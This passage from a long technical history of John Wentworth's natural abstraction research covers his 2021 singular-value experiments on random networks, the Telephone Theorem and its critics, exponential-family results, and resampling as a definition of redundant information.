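The rank is 1 because everything passes through M. Sullivant and colleagues proved a general version of this. They define a *trek* between two variables as a pair of directed paths that start from a common source, one ending at each variable. For almost all choices of weights, the rank of C equals the smallest number of variables that block every trek between X and Y. (A variable counts twice if it has to block the paths on both sides.) *A Versatile Causal Discovery Framework to Allow Causally-Related Hidden Variables* (2023) gives an example of a network in which two hidden variables block every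 trek between two groups of three variables, so the three-by-three table between the groups has rank 2.

But exact rank can be misleading. If we add a direct arrow from X₂ to Y₂ with a weight of 0.001 to the five-variable network, the 6 in the table becomes 6.001, the rows are no longer multiples of each other, and the rank rises to 2. Yet a forecaster who keeps only X₁ + 2X₂ loses almost no accuracy.

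A *singular value decomposition* shows such differences of degree. It takes a weighted sum of the X variables and a weighted sum of the Y variables, with the squared weights in each adding up to 1, and finds the pair of sums with the largest covariance. It then finds the pair with the next-largest covariance among those whose weights are at right angles to the first pair's, and so on. These covariances are the singular values of C, and the number of nonzero ones is its rank. In the altered network, the singular values are about 7.07 and 0.00014.

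### The experiment of April 2021

Wentworth built a random linear-Gaussian network of about 50,000 variables. He laid it out as a Delaunay triangulation, which joins scattered points in a plane into triangles by linking close neighbours, so two points far apart in the plane are also many steps apart in the network. He drew the weights on the arrows from a normal distribution with variance 2/3. He picked three neighbourhoods of roughly 110 variables each and computed the covariances between the first and each of the other two.

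The leading singular values, with each one's size relative to the largest, were as follows.

| | Neighbourhoods 1 and 2 | Relative size | Neighbourhoods 1 and 3 | Relative size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 599,000 | 1 | 7.5 × 10¹¹ | 1 |
| 2nd | 122 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.9 × 10¹⁰ | 0.08 |
| 3rd | 0.19 | 3 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.5 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 4th | 0.0010 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2,240 | 3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 5th | 0.00020 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 14.6 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
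| 6th | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.5 | 3 × 10⁻¹² |
| 7th | 5.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻¹² | 0.10 | 1 × 10⁻¹³ |
| 8th | 4.9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 0.018 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

Ordinary computer arithmetic carries about 16 significant digits, and Wentworth estimated that a calculation like this one often loses half of them. He therefore distrusted values below about 10⁻⁸ of the largest. By his count, the first pair had at most 7 nonzero singular values and the second pair at most 8, and both probably had about 3. If so, about three numbers summarized everything in neighbourhood 1's 109 variables that was relevant to either distant target.

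He then compared the two summaries of neighbourhood 1. Each singular value comes with a summary direction, which is a list of weights on the neighbourhood's variables. The first two directions for one target correlated at about .996 with the first two for the other. Two random lists of 109 weights would typically correlate at around ±0.1, so chance does not explain the match. The next few correlations were also large, and the rest fell to the level of noise. Wentworth concluded that two of the three summary variables were the same for both targets, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

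Other runs of the program gave similar results, with summaries of 2, 4 or 5 variables and varying numbers of shared directions. The main failures came when two of the randomly chosen neighbourhoods were very close together or overlapped. The slides for Wentworth's Topos Institute talk show the same singular values as the first pair, so they do not provide evidence from another run.

Wentworth checked whether the small summaries were just the variables on the edge of a neighbourhood. Those variables form a Markov blanket around the neighbourhood, so they are always a valid summary of it, whatever the target. When he fixed the centre of a neighbourhood and increased its radius, the number of edge variables grew, but the number of summary variables stayed flat.

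Wentworth also tried Erdős–Rényi graphs, in which every pair of variables is equally likely to be linked. Variables in such a graph are rarely far apart; with 50,000 variables and six links each, a typical pair is only about six steps apart. He expected these networks to abstract badly, and was surprised that 10 or 12 summary variables were enough. The summaries for different targets agreed in some cases but not in others.

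A third concern was the size of the weights. If they are small enough, noise wipes out all information over a distance and the summary is empty. If they are large enough, the whole network moves together and one number describes it. Wentworth chose the variance of 2/3 to put the network at the transition between these two trivial regimes, and argued that a system that abstracts well there should abstract well everywhere. That is plausible for the size of the summary, because the summary needs at most one number at either extreme.

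### What counts as zero

The estimate of three depends on the choice of cut-off. At a cut-off of 1% of the largest singular value, the first pair needs one summary variable and the second pair needs two. At 10⁻⁵ the counts are two and three, at 10⁻⁸ three and three, and at 10⁻¹⁵ seven and eight. Wentworth's cut-off reflects his computer's rounding errors, which have nothing to do with how useful a variable is for prediction.

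The exact rank is probably larger than any of these counts. Random normal weights satisfy the condition in the theorem of Sullivant and colleagues with probability 1, so the exact rank is the number of variables needed to block every trek between the neighbourhoods. A sheet of triangles offers many separate routes from one place to another, so three variables, or even eight, are unlikely to block them all. More likely, some features fade much faster than others. If one feature keeps 90% of its strength at each step and another keeps half, 20 steps leave 12% of the first and about a millionth of the second. Both still count towards the exact rank, but only the first is worth including in a summary. If so, the count stays flat as the neighbourhoods grow because features fade at different rates, and the three-number summary is a very good approximation to a much longer exact one.

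Measurement units are another problem, because changing a variable's unit multiplies a row or column of C by a constant, which changes the singular values but not the rank. Suppose X and Y share two features. Both copies of the first have a standard deviation of 1,000 and correlate at only 0.1, so their covariance is 100,000. Both copies of the second have a standard deviation of 0.001 and correlate at 0.999, so their covariance is about a millionth. The second feature counts as zero by Wentworth's criterion, even though it carries about 4.5 bits of mutual information and the first carries less than 0.01. Correlations do not depend on units, and the singular values of a suitably rescaled C give the information in bits directly.

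Scale might also explain part of the agreement between the summary directions. If a few variables in neighbourhood 1 vary far more than the rest, they dominate its covariances with every target, and the leading directions will put most of their weight on them whatever the target. A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* asked whether principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sums of a set of variables that vary most, would give the same summary from neighbourhood 1 alone. Wentworth replied that it should if the neighbourhood was large enough to contain several chunks far apart, because information that travels far inside a neighbourhood is also likely to travel beyond it. The commenter added that the two methods might give different summaries in designed systems, where engineers keep noise low and remove redundancy.

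The summary directions also need a correction when the variables within a neighbourhood are correlated. Suppose X₂ is 0.9X₁ plus noise, and Y depends on X₁ alone. Both X₁ and X₂ covary with Y, so the singular value decomposition gives weight to both, although the smallest summary is just X₁. The factor K⁻¹ in the formula C K⁻¹ x makes this correction. The correction does not change the number of summary variables, and two sets of directions that span the same space still do after it is applied. But it can magnify small differences, so a correlation of .996 between the uncorrected directions does not guarantee that the summaries agree as closely.

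A commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* had suggested that it would be better to ask how much far-away information each additional summary variable adds than how many singular values are nonzero. He expected each variable to add less than the one before, with no sharp cutoff. For instance, even after a summary of a gas contains everything in the ideal gas law, checking for wind currents in the box adds a little more information. If information rises steeply for the first few variables and then levels off, the system abstracts well, and we can see this without deciding which singular values count as zero.

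Despite these reservations, the singular values fall so steeply that the experiment is real evidence for abstractability in this type of network. It provides little evidence about the other two sub-claims, since people have no everyday concepts for regions of a random network, and Wentworth didn't train any learning system on it. The experiment also leaves out control, because effects along different paths almost never cancel when the weights are random and independent. Another commenter pointed out that living things and machines often adjust many variables together to hold one quantity steady. For example, a thermostat turns up the heating just enough to cancel the cold outside, so the indoor temperature barely depends on the weather even though several paths connect them.

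### Why the method did not extend to chaos

The linear method applies to systems in which noise is small and stays small. Wentworth noted that, in practice, this means systems with some kind of friction in most of their possible motions. A gas is not one of them, and neither is the weather. He hoped to reach at least some chaotic systems by treating them as linear within small regions. If F is the rule that takes the state of a system to its state one step later, then for a small deviation δ,

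F(x + δ) ≈ F(x) + J δ,

where J, the *Jacobian*, is the table of the derivatives of F at x. A small, normally distributed uncertainty about x stays approximately normal after one such step, so the covariance method works for that step.

A commenter on *Computing Natural Abstractions* wanted to do the same with neural networks, by taking the Jacobian of all the neurons' activations at one input and looking for groups of neurons that respond to different properties of that input. Wentworth thought this could not work every time, because it meant solving the #P-hard part of the problem directly. But he thought it would solve a lot of problems if it worked well in practice.

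His own plan, as he recounts in the September 2021 update to *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, was to calculate something like a Lyapunov exponent in a small region and use it to deduce which information chaos erases. A *Lyapunov exponent* measures how fast small errors grow. It is the average logarithm of the factor by which each step of a trajectory multiplies an error.

Two simple rules show why this fails. The first doubles a number at every step. The second doubles it and then discards the whole-number part, so 0.7 becomes 0.4. Suppose an observer knows that the starting value is 0.3, give or take 0.001. After ten steps of the first rule, the value is 307.2, give or take about 1, so the forecast is still accurate in relative terms. Under the second rule, only the part after the decimal point remains, and it could be anything from 0 to 1, so knowing the approximate starting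 value no longer helps the observer predict it.

Yet within a small interval around 0.3 the two rules are identical, each with a slope of 2. Both also have a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2. *From Deterministic Chaos to Anomalous Diffusion* (2008) calculates it for the second rule, and the same calculation gives the same result for the first. The information disappears when the second rule folds large values back on top of small ones, and an observer confined to the interval never sees the fold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) uses a similar example, a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. That rule is unstable but not chaotic, because the number never comes back near its starting point. According to the entry, the philosopher Robert Batterman considers the combination of stretching and folding a necessary condition for chaos.

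In an explanation he called hand-wavy, Wentworth said that a chaotic trajectory eventually returns as close as you like to its starting point without hitting it exactly. A linear approximation describes the motion well inside a small box around that point, but the big loop that brings the trajectory back lies outside the box.

In a small enough region where nothing stands still, one can choose coordinates in which all the trajectories of a smoothly moving system are parallel straight lines. Each trajectory stays on its line, so any label for the lines is a conserved quantity inside the region. A system with a million coordinates has 999,999 independent ones. But when a trajectory leaves the region and comes back, it usually returns on a different line, and most of the labels change. For a gas in a box, energy is one of the few that stay the same. Since all the labels are conserved inside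 the region, no measurement made there can distinguish energy from the others.

Errors also grow at different rates in different parts of a system's state space. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the logistic map, x → αx(1 − x), where errors grow quickly near 0 and 1 but shrink around 0.5, even when the map as a whole is chaotic. For the Lorenz system, a simplified model of convection in a fluid, *How to test for partially predictable chaos* reports local rates of error growth that range widely around their long-run averages, with no evident connection to the shape of the set on which the trajectories settle.

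*How to test for partially predictable chaos* (2016) reports a variance of 5.6 in the local values of the neutral exponent in one chaotic regime. Errors in the neutral direction neither grow nor shrink in the long run, but someone who measured them at a single point could easily conclude that they do one or the other.

A program could instead combine the Jacobians along the whole trajectory. *Dynamics, Complexity and Time Series Analysis* (2026) defines a system's exponents this way, as averages over a trajectory, with m exponents for an m-dimensional system. These averages measure how fast errors grow, but systems with the same exponent can differ in what they erase, as the two doubling rules show. An abstraction requires a formula for the quantities that survive, and the averages don't provide one.

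Wentworth concluded that local linear approximation could not work for chaotic systems. It could still measure how quickly trajectories separate within a region, but he needed to know what information remained after they had separated. He had counted on a quick cycle of experiments on increasingly complex systems, and now had no promising one to try. He went back to theory, starting from the conserved quantities that physicists used to describe chaotic systems such as gases.

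## The Telephone Theorem: replacing integrals with constraints (2021)

Physicists can predict a gas from a few conserved quantities because chaos erases their other information about it. In August 2021 Wentworth published a theorem that extends this idea to noisy systems and to distance in any direction, including through space. He called it the Telephone Theorem, after the game in which players whisper a message down a line. Mishearings accumulate until the message is garbled, though its rough length often survives.

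### The theorem and its proof

Let M₀ be the part of the world someone wants to know about, and let M₁, M₂, M₃, … be nested Markov blankets around it. If M₀ is a hot toaster, the blankets can be successive layers of the surrounding air. If M₀ is the present state of a gas, they can be its complete states at later moments. Anything that travels from M₀ to an outer blanket must pass through every blanket inside it.

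According to the theorem, in the limit of large n, some function fₙ(Mₙ) contains everything that Mₙ reveals about M₀, and these functions satisfy

fₙ(Mₙ) = fₙ₊₁(Mₙ₊₁)

with probability 1. Wentworth calls such an equation a *deterministic constraint*. Someone who knows one layer can use it to work out a feature of the next layer without error. For the gas, the feature consists of the energy, the number of molecules and the volume.

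The proof starts from the mutual information between each blanket and M₀. The blanket Mₙ₊₁ depends on M₀ only through Mₙ, so it cannot hold information about M₀ that Mₙ lacks. The mutual information therefore never rises from one layer to the next. It also never falls below zero, so it must approach a limit, and the loss at each step must shrink towards zero. That loss is

I(M₀; Mₙ) − I(M₀; Mₙ₊₁) = I(M₀; Mₙ | Mₙ₊₁),

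where the right-hand side is the amount that Mₙ would still teach someone who already knew Mₙ₊₁.

Suppose the loss at some step is exactly zero. Then Mₙ has nothing to add to Mₙ₊₁, so

P[M₀ | Mₙ, Mₙ₊₁] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁].

But Mₙ is a Markov blanket, so Mₙ₊₁ adds no information about M₀ once Mₙ is known either, and the left-hand side also equals P[M₀ | Mₙ]. Hence P[M₀ | Mₙ] = P[M₀ | Mₙ₊₁] for every pair of values that can occur together. Let fₙ be the function that sends each value of Mₙ to the distribution P[M₀ | Mₙ]. The last equation is then the deterministic constraint, and fₙ(Mₙ) is the smallest summary of Mₙ that keeps all its information about M₀.

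Wentworth found the two halves of this argument separately, as he recounts in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*. He first proved that only deterministic constraints conserve information perfectly, but dropped the result as a dead end because he wanted something that applied to probabilistic systems. Two and a half months later, while looking at a diagram of nested blankets, he noticed that the mutual information has to level off, so far enough out, even a noisy system nearly conserves the information that remains.

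A commenter objected that people often lose information and get it back. For example, a listener who misses a word can ask the speaker a week later to repeat it. But the speaker still remembers the word during that week, so a set of variables that leaves out the speaker is not a Markov blanket. Another commenter pointed out that starlight seems to cross light-years in a single hop. Wentworth replied that the light still passes through many layers of nearly empty space, and that it feels like one hop because each layer transmits the information almost perfectly.

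Information can change form as it is passed on without being lost. The air some distance from the toaster is cooler than the toaster, but someone who knows how much cooler can correct for the difference. Only unpredictable changes, such as those caused by small air currents, destroy information about the toaster's temperature.

### A copied bit and a copied string

Suppose a line of clerks passes along a single bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and each clerk miscopies it with probability 1%. The nth copy is correct with probability (1 + 0.98ⁿ)/2. The first copy has 0.92 bits of information about the original, and the tenth has 0.56. The hundredth has only about 0.013 and is correct 56.6% of the time, little better than a coin toss.

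Here f₁₀₀ maps a copy that reads 1 to the forecast "56.6% for 1" and a copy that reads 0 to "43.4% for 1". Further along the line, both forecasts approach 50%. The constraint holds in the limit only because f becomes a constant, which carries no information.

A bit can survive being copied down an endless line of imperfect clerks if their error rates fall fast enough. If clerk n makes a mistake with probability 1%/n², each copy matches the original at least 98.3% of the time, however long the line is. The theorem allows for this because the constraint only has to become exact in the limit.

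Wentworth's own example of a constraint that is never exact uses string. Someone cuts two new pieces to match the length of a string, throws the original away, and repeats the process with each new piece. Layer n has 2ⁿ strings. Each cut adds an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ, say 1 mm.

By layer 20 there are about a million strings, each typically off by 4.5 mm. But their average is off by only about 1 mm, because its standard deviation is

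σ √(1 − 1/2ⁿ),

which never exceeds σ. Most of this error comes from the first few cuts, when there are too few strings for the errors to cancel. Later cuts hardly matter: the averages of layers 20 and 21 typically differ by less than a thousandth of a millimetre.

If the original lengths vary with a standard deviation of 10 mm, the average retains at least 3.3 bits of information about the original length at every layer. In a single line of strings, where each piece is the pattern for only one new piece, the errors accumulate, so the hundredth piece retains 0.5 bits and the ten-thousandth retains less than 0.01.

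The average is the f of the theorem, up to relabelling. Two successive averages are never exactly equal, but the difference between them shrinks towards zero. Wentworth suspected that every constraint that becomes exact only in the limit involves an average of independent errors. The example of the bit with improving clerks seems to be a counterexample, though an artificial one, since it includes no reason for the clerks to improve.

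### Solving equations instead of integrals

Wentworth thought the theorem's main advantage was computational. A program can look for deterministic constraints by solving for functions that agree on neighbouring layers, without summing over every state of the variables between two distant places. He acknowledged that this is not easy in general, but expected it to be much more tractable than computing the integrals.

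Consider a ball rolling among fixed posts on a frictionless table, with velocity u in one direction and v in the other. Each bounce turns the ball through an unpredictable angle without changing its speed. To compute the probabilities of its velocity after a thousand bounces directly, one would integrate over a thousand unknown angles. Instead, suppose a program looks for a conserved quantity of the form

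a·u² + b·uv + c·v².

A 90-degree turn changes (u, v) to (−v, u) and the quantity to c·u² − b·uv + a·v². This equals the original expression for all velocities only if a = c and b = 0. That leaves u² + v², the square of the speed, which turns through any other angle also conserve. The program finds this quantity without computing any probabilities.

The solution is also small enough to store. A quadratic function of 20 variables has 210 coefficients for its squares and products, whereas the table for the two chunks of the chair had 10⁴⁰ entries. Wentworth calls functions like f "features" and expected them to be much easier to work with than full distributions. Statistical mechanics, which derives the behaviour of matter from its molecules, already uses conserved quantities very successfully to describe chaotic systems, but only for predictions over time.

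The saving depends on guessing the right kind of function. If the program had tried only weighted sums of u and v, it would have found nothing. *Natural Abstractions* raises the related problem that information theory does not measure how hard information is to extract. Suppose each layer holds an encrypted copy of the layer before. Every layer then contains all the information about M₀, and exact constraints exist, but a program would have to break the cipher to find them.

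A constraint between two layers also may not concern M₀. If a second ball rolls onto the table at layer 50, the later layers conserve its speed too, even though that speed may be unrelated to the source. A search between neighbouring layers therefore finds candidates, and one still has to check which carry information about M₀.

### What the theorem leaves open

Leon Lang, who later co-wrote *Natural Abstractions*, commented that the theorem seemed close to a tautology, though he found the proof non-trivial. He read it as claiming, first, that keeping the distribution P[M₀ | Mₙ] is enough to predict M₀ from Mₙ, which is true by definition. The second claim is that these distributions change less and less as n grows, because the loss of information cannot continue forever. Lang thought Wentworth really wanted to replace the distributions with familiar quantities, such as the pressure of a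 gas or the length of a message, but he saw no general way to find them.

His criticism is fair as applied to the theorem itself. Defining fₙ as P[M₀ | Mₙ] doesn't help a program, because computing that distribution is the original intractable problem. The practical value has to come from finding constraints some other way, as with the ball, and the theorem doesn't provide a method for finding them.

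Lang also noticed that the theorem doesn't match Wentworth's earlier definition of an abstraction as a summary of a nearby object that is good enough for predicting anything far away. In the theorem, the nearby object M₀ stays fixed, and fₙ summarizes ever more distant layers to predict M₀. So it is unclear whether any information about M₀ can be thrown away.

In the clerks example, the hundredth copy is slightly more likely to read 1 if the original bit was 1, so the smallest exact summary of the original for predicting that copy is still the whole bit. The same is true at any finite distance, even when the bit is almost useless for prediction.

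Lang finally pointed out that Wentworth's written proof covered only the case in which the information stops falling at some layer, although it may keep falling ever more slowly. Chan, Lang and Jenner closed this gap in 2023 by proving that for any sequence of blankets whose variables are discrete or have a probability density, the summaries fₙ(Mₙ) converge in probability to a limit. This means that for any tolerance, the chance that fₙ(Mₙ) differs from the limit by more than that tolerance goes to zero as n grows. This version covers the strings, whose averages never satisfy the constraint exactly.

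However, even the formal theorem gives no rate of convergence. Its proof implies only a weak bound. If M₁ has 10 bits of information about M₀, all the later losses add up to at most 10 bits, so no more than 1,000 layers can lose 0.01 bits or more. But those layers could come anywhere in the sequence, so we can't use the bound to determine whether information is nearly constant at a particular distance.

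Chan and his co-authors consider this a serious problem because most interesting abstractions exist at finite distances. The rotation speed of a gear matters to someone standing a few feet away, but noise erases that information long before it could reach another galaxy, so in the limit it counts as lost, just like the vibration of one atom. Similarly, if each clerk makes a mistake only once in a million copies, the thousandth copy still has 0.99 bits of information about the original. By the millionth copy, only about 0.013 bits are left, so under the theorem this bit also counts as lost, just like the one that careless clerks lose within a hundred copies.

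One could instead look for plateaus, long stretches of layers over which the information hardly falls. One commenter proposed something similar, asking how many orders of magnitude a piece of information travels instead of whether it travels forever. Wentworth agreed that a theory for finite distances was the right goal, but later said it had turned out to be harder than he expected.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization, made the same complaint more forcefully in a 2023 review of Wentworth's research. Soares shared the underlying hope that concepts such as "window" might be like the energy of a gas, which even a superintelligence would have to use for long-range prediction.

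But a window is not a conserved quantity, so the theory would have to work without perfect conservation. Soares examined a related theorem of Wentworth's about redundant information and found that it held only for infinitely many variables. He also found an example in which the mutual information in the infinite case was not the limit of its values in the finite cases. Since there are only finitely many windows, he concluded that the theorem did not apply to them. More generally, he thought that Wentworth had good intuitions but claimed more in English than his mathematics supported.

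Abstractability is the claim that far-away information fits into a summary much smaller than the system. After proving the Telephone Theorem, Wentworth wrote, "I think this claim is now basically proven." Chan and his co-authors disagreed, because the theorem doesn't limit the size of the summary, fₙ(Mₙ). If each layer is an exact copy of a one-terabyte disk, the constraint holds perfectly and the summary is eight trillion bits long.

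Wentworth conceded the point. He said he had been overexcited, and that intuitions from physics had led him to treat deterministic constraints as always low-dimensional. In hindsight, he thought this was arguably false in general. The theorem therefore does little to establish abstractability, which remains an empirical claim whose best support comes from examples such as gears and gases.

### Exponential families

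Even a short summary does not fully solve the storage problem. Given the temperature of a gas, the probability distribution over the states of all its molecules could still be arbitrarily complicated. Wentworth hoped to use a theorem that Koopman, Pitman and Darmois found independently in the 1930s to show that this distribution usually has a simple form.

Their theorem concerns someone who estimates the unknown parameters Θ of a distribution from independent samples X₁, X₂ and so on. Under certain conditions, a summary whose length stays fixed as the samples accumulate exists only if the distribution belongs to an *exponential family*, which means that

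P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(w(Θ) · Σ g(Xᵢ)) · Π h(Xᵢ).

The function g turns each sample into a short list of features, w gives each feature a weight that depends on the parameters, h does not depend on the parameters, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The summary is the sum of the features over all samples. For a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the features are x and x², and the weights are μ/σ² and −1/(2σ²). The samples 2, 4 and 9 reduce to the two sums 15 and 101. A million more samples would change these sums, but the summary would still be two numbers.

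Wentworth extended the theorem in *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois* (2021) to variables that form a Bayes net. Let cᵢ stand for the values of the direct causes of Xᵢ, and let Θ₀ be any fixed reference value of the parameters. If D numbers summarize everything in the variables that is relevant to Θ, then

P[X | Θ] = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(w(Θ) · Σ gᵢ(xᵢ, cᵢ)) · Π P[xᵢ | cᵢ, Θ₀] · Π P[xⱼ | cⱼ, Θ],

where i runs over the ordinary variables and j over a limited set of exceptions. For the ordinary variables, Θ enters only through at most D weights. The exceptions can depend on Θ in any way.

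The exceptions consist of at most D variables, their Markov blankets and the direct effects of the variables in those blankets. If no variable has more than k others in its Markov blanket, there are fewer than k²D exceptions. In a circuit of simple logic gates, where k is 6, a three-number summary has fewer than 108 exceptions, even if the circuit has a million gates. The result depends on sparse connections, because if k were 1,000, the bound would be three million, and every variable in a system of a million could be an exception.

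The proof takes the logarithm of P[X | Θ]/P[X | Θ₀], which turns the product of factors into a sum with one term per variable. It then applies a result from a companion post, *The Additive Summary Equation*, about sums that depend on only D numbers. In the simplest case, where the variables are independent given Θ, each term can be treated as a list of numbers, one for each possible value of Θ. Changing a variable moves its list in some direction. Since D numbers determine the whole sum, all the variables together can produce at most D independent directions.

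We now pick at most D variables that produce as many independent directions as possible, and hold them at the values where they do so. Any other variable can move the sum only along these directions, since a new one would exceed the maximum. All the other terms therefore vary within the same D-dimensional space, and they add up to one list of D features. The variables held fixed are the exceptions. In a network, they also appear in their neighbours' terms, so the neighbours are exceptions too.

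Commenters on the post pointed out two conditions that it had not stated. First, the range of possible values must not depend on the parameters. For example, if samples are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown maximum, the largest sample is a one-number summary, but the distributions do not form an exponential family. Second, the summary must be a smooth function of the data. Otherwise, one could pack any number of measurements into a single number by interleaving their digits (0.12 and 0.34 become 0.1324), and the length of a summary would be meaningless.

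Soares objected that the theorem assumes what needs explaining. It starts from a short summary of the data and derives the exponential form, but the difficult question is why the world so often permits short summaries and how to find them. He also pointed out that a short list of parameters does not guarantee a short summary. Suppose many instruments measure one unknown length, and their errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which occasionally produces enormous errors. The parameter is a single number, but no smooth summary shorter than the full list of readings keeps all the information about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a big gap and said he had kept confusing the size of the parameters with the size of the summary.

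Short summaries can also exist outside exponential families if the variables are not independent. A later post on the forum LessWrong, *KPD is a weak obstruction*, describes a sheet of carbon containing two isotopes, where an experimenter knows only their overall proportions. Many probability models fit those proportions and need no other summary, but they disagree about how often a given hexagon of atoms contains, say, five of the lighter isotope. Only one of them treats the atoms as independent, and it is also the only one that belongs to an exponential family. This doesn't contradict Wentworth's version, which replaces independence with sparse connections, but it shows how much the conclusion depends on that condition.

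### One formula for every direction

Each sequence of blankets has its own constraints and therefore its own summary. There are still far too many sequences for a program to search for constraints along each one. In September 2021 Wentworth guessed a single formula that would cover them all. If x is the low-level state of the world and h the values of its high-level variables, then, apart from a small number of exceptions,

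P[x | h] = (1/Z(h)) · exp(λ(h) · Σ fᵢ(x)) · P[x | h₀].

Each fᵢ depends only on a few neighbouring low-level variables, λ(h) gives the weights, and h₀ is a fixed reference value of h. In the reference distribution P[x | h₀], distant parts of the world carry no information about one another, so all long-range dependence comes from the exponential term.

An ideal gas at an unknown temperature T fits this pattern. The low-level state x contains the velocities of the molecules, fᵢ is the kinetic energy of molecule i, and the weight is 1/(kT₀) − 1/(kT), where T₀ is a reference temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. A few fast molecules suggest that the gas is hot and that the others are fast too, but once the temperature is known, the speed of one molecule doesn't help predict the speed of another. The total kinetic energy contains all the information the velocities carry about the temperature.

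Under this formula, the constraints for any sequence of blankets are sums over some of the same local functions fᵢ. For a flat sheet of 100 by 100 patches, a program would need only about 10,000 sets of local functions, one for each patch, and could add them up along any boundary. Wentworth thought this was close to something he could code and test in reasonably large simulations.

He had rough arguments for the formula under extra assumptions, but no general proof, and did not yet know how to find the functions fᵢ from a low-level model. His later attempt to derive an exponential form for redundant information also failed. Without the formula, a program still had to choose a sequence of blankets before it could look for a constraint, and a different choice could give a different summary.

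## Abstraction as redundant information, and the proof that failed (2022 to 2023)

Anyone who measures a small patch of a gear can work out how fast the whole gear is turning, so the gear holds that information many times over. In *Abstractions as Redundant Information*, from early 2022, Wentworth based his second definition of abstraction on this kind of redundancy. Unlike the first definition, it doesn't require anyone to say what counts as far away.

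### Redrawing one variable at a time

Suppose someone has the genomes of 1,000 people and loses one. Most positions are the same in the other 999 genomes, so those letters are easy to restore. Where 10% of the others carry a mutation, the best replacement includes it with a probability of about 10%. Only the information that the lost genome shared with the others can be recovered.

Wentworth turned this into a general procedure he called resampling. It starts with variables X₁, …, X_N, their joint distribution, and one value for each variable.

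1. Pick one variable at random and discard its value.
2. Draw a new value for it from its distribution given the current values of all the others.
3. Repeat the first two steps for a long time.
4. See what the final values still reveal about the initial ones.

X⁰ is the initial state, and X^∞ is the state after arbitrarily many redraws. The amount of redundant information is the mutual information I(X⁰; X^∞). The corresponding summary, F(X⁰), is the distribution P[X^∞ | X⁰]. This is the smallest summary from the first definition, with the sampler's final state as the target instead of a distant part of the world.

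In the gear example, each variable describes the hundred or so atoms in one tiny patch. A redrawn patch gets new vibrations, but its average motion has to match the rotation speed implied by the other patches. After many redraws, every vibration has been replaced, but the rotation speed is unchanged.

The procedure also covers concepts that don't depend on distance. Someone who examines a few pencils learns that pencils are wood with a graphite core, and can then predict what the next pencil is made of, however near or far apart the pencils are.

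### When slow mixing is the signal

Statisticians already use this procedure, called Gibbs sampling, to draw samples from joint distributions that are too complicated to sample directly. They usually go through the variables in a fixed order, whereas Wentworth picks them at random. The starting values are arbitrary, but early samples depend on them. The time this dependence takes to fade is called the mixing time, and statisticians want it to be short. *Natural Abstractions* points out that one cause of long mixing times is redundant information, which is what Wentworth wants to detect.

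Wentworth's simplest example has two variables, a fair coin and a written record of how it landed. If the record is always right, redrawing either variable from the other gives the same value as before, so the bit survives forever. The equality of coin and record is a deterministic constraint, and he argued that only such constraints preserve information indefinitely.

If the record is wrong 10% of the time and the redraws alternate between coin and record, each new value copies the other variable's current value with a 10% chance of error. After t redraws, the newest value has a correlation of 0.8ᵗ with the original record. The correlation falls to 0.11 after ten redraws, when less than 0.01 bits of information remain, and to about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ after a hundred.

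More records make the bit last much longer. Suppose several people record the coin independently, each with a 10% chance of error, and a round consists of redrawing the coin and then every record. With one record, the coin changes sides in 18% of rounds. With ten records, it changes about once in 970 rounds, because a change usually requires about half the records to be wrong at the same time. With a hundred, it changes about once in 2.6 × 10²³ rounds. The sampler would still lose the coin's original value eventually, but nobody could run it long enough to see this.

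Wentworth's other example is a stick of length L that someone measures n times, with independent, normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ. Each round redraws L given the measurements, then all the measurements given L. The new L falls about σ/√n from the old average, and the new average falls about σ/√n from the new L. These random steps partly cancel, so after t rounds the average has typically drifted by

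σ √(2t/n).

With 10,000 measurements and errors of 1 mm, the drift is 0.1 mm after 50 rounds, 1 mm after 5,000 and 10 mm after 500,000.

The limit therefore depends on whether n or t goes to infinity first. If n does, the drift vanishes and the length is perfectly conserved. If t does, the drift grows until the starting value is lost. If t is always half of n, the drift stays at σ. Wentworth left the choice of limit for mathematicians to sort out. For practical purposes, he wanted the information that takes a long time to disappear. That requires a threshold for how long is long enough, much as the linear experiment of 2021 needed a cut-off for its singular values.

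### One summary for every direction

Wentworth claimed two theorems about resampling in systems where each variable interacts directly with only a few neighbours.

The first is that resampling preserves locality. If the joint distribution of X factors over a graph, either directed (a Bayes net) or undirected, then P[X^∞ | X⁰] factors over the same graph. In the gear, once the rotation speed is known, the leftover vibrations in one patch depend on a distant patch only through the metal in between. An engineer could then study one part of the gear in detail using only the speed and the neighbouring parts.

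The second theorem connects the two definitions of abstraction. Let F(X) contain everything that resampling conserves. Then for any infinite sequence of nested Markov blankets B₁, B₂, … that do not overlap,

I(B₁; Bₙ | F(X)) → 0 as n → ∞.

In words, distant parts of the system are independent given F, and the same F works whichever direction counts as distant.

The idea behind this comes from the Telephone Theorem, according to which information travels far only if neighbouring blankets both determine it. Suppose Bₙ and Bₙ₊₁ both determine some quantity exactly, and the sampler redraws a variable in Bₙ. The quantity can still be calculated from Bₙ₊₁, so the new draw must be consistent with it. No single redraw can change the quantity, so F contains it.

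Wentworth regarded the agreement between two intuitive definitions as strong evidence that he was on the right track. The evidence would be stronger if he had reached them independently, but by his own account he noticed that the Telephone Theorem required redundancy, devised resampling from there, and only afterwards thought of abstraction as redundant information.

### The claim that abstractions were "roughly-tractable"

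The locality theorem mattered most for computation. Wentworth's exponential-family theorem of 2021 applies to a sparsely connected system with a short summary, and he hoped to apply it to the sampler's output, with the final state X^∞ as the data and the initial state X⁰ as the unknown parameters. If F was short and P[X^∞ | X⁰] had the same sparse graph as the original system, the theorem would give that distribution an exponential form built from local features, apart from a few exceptions.

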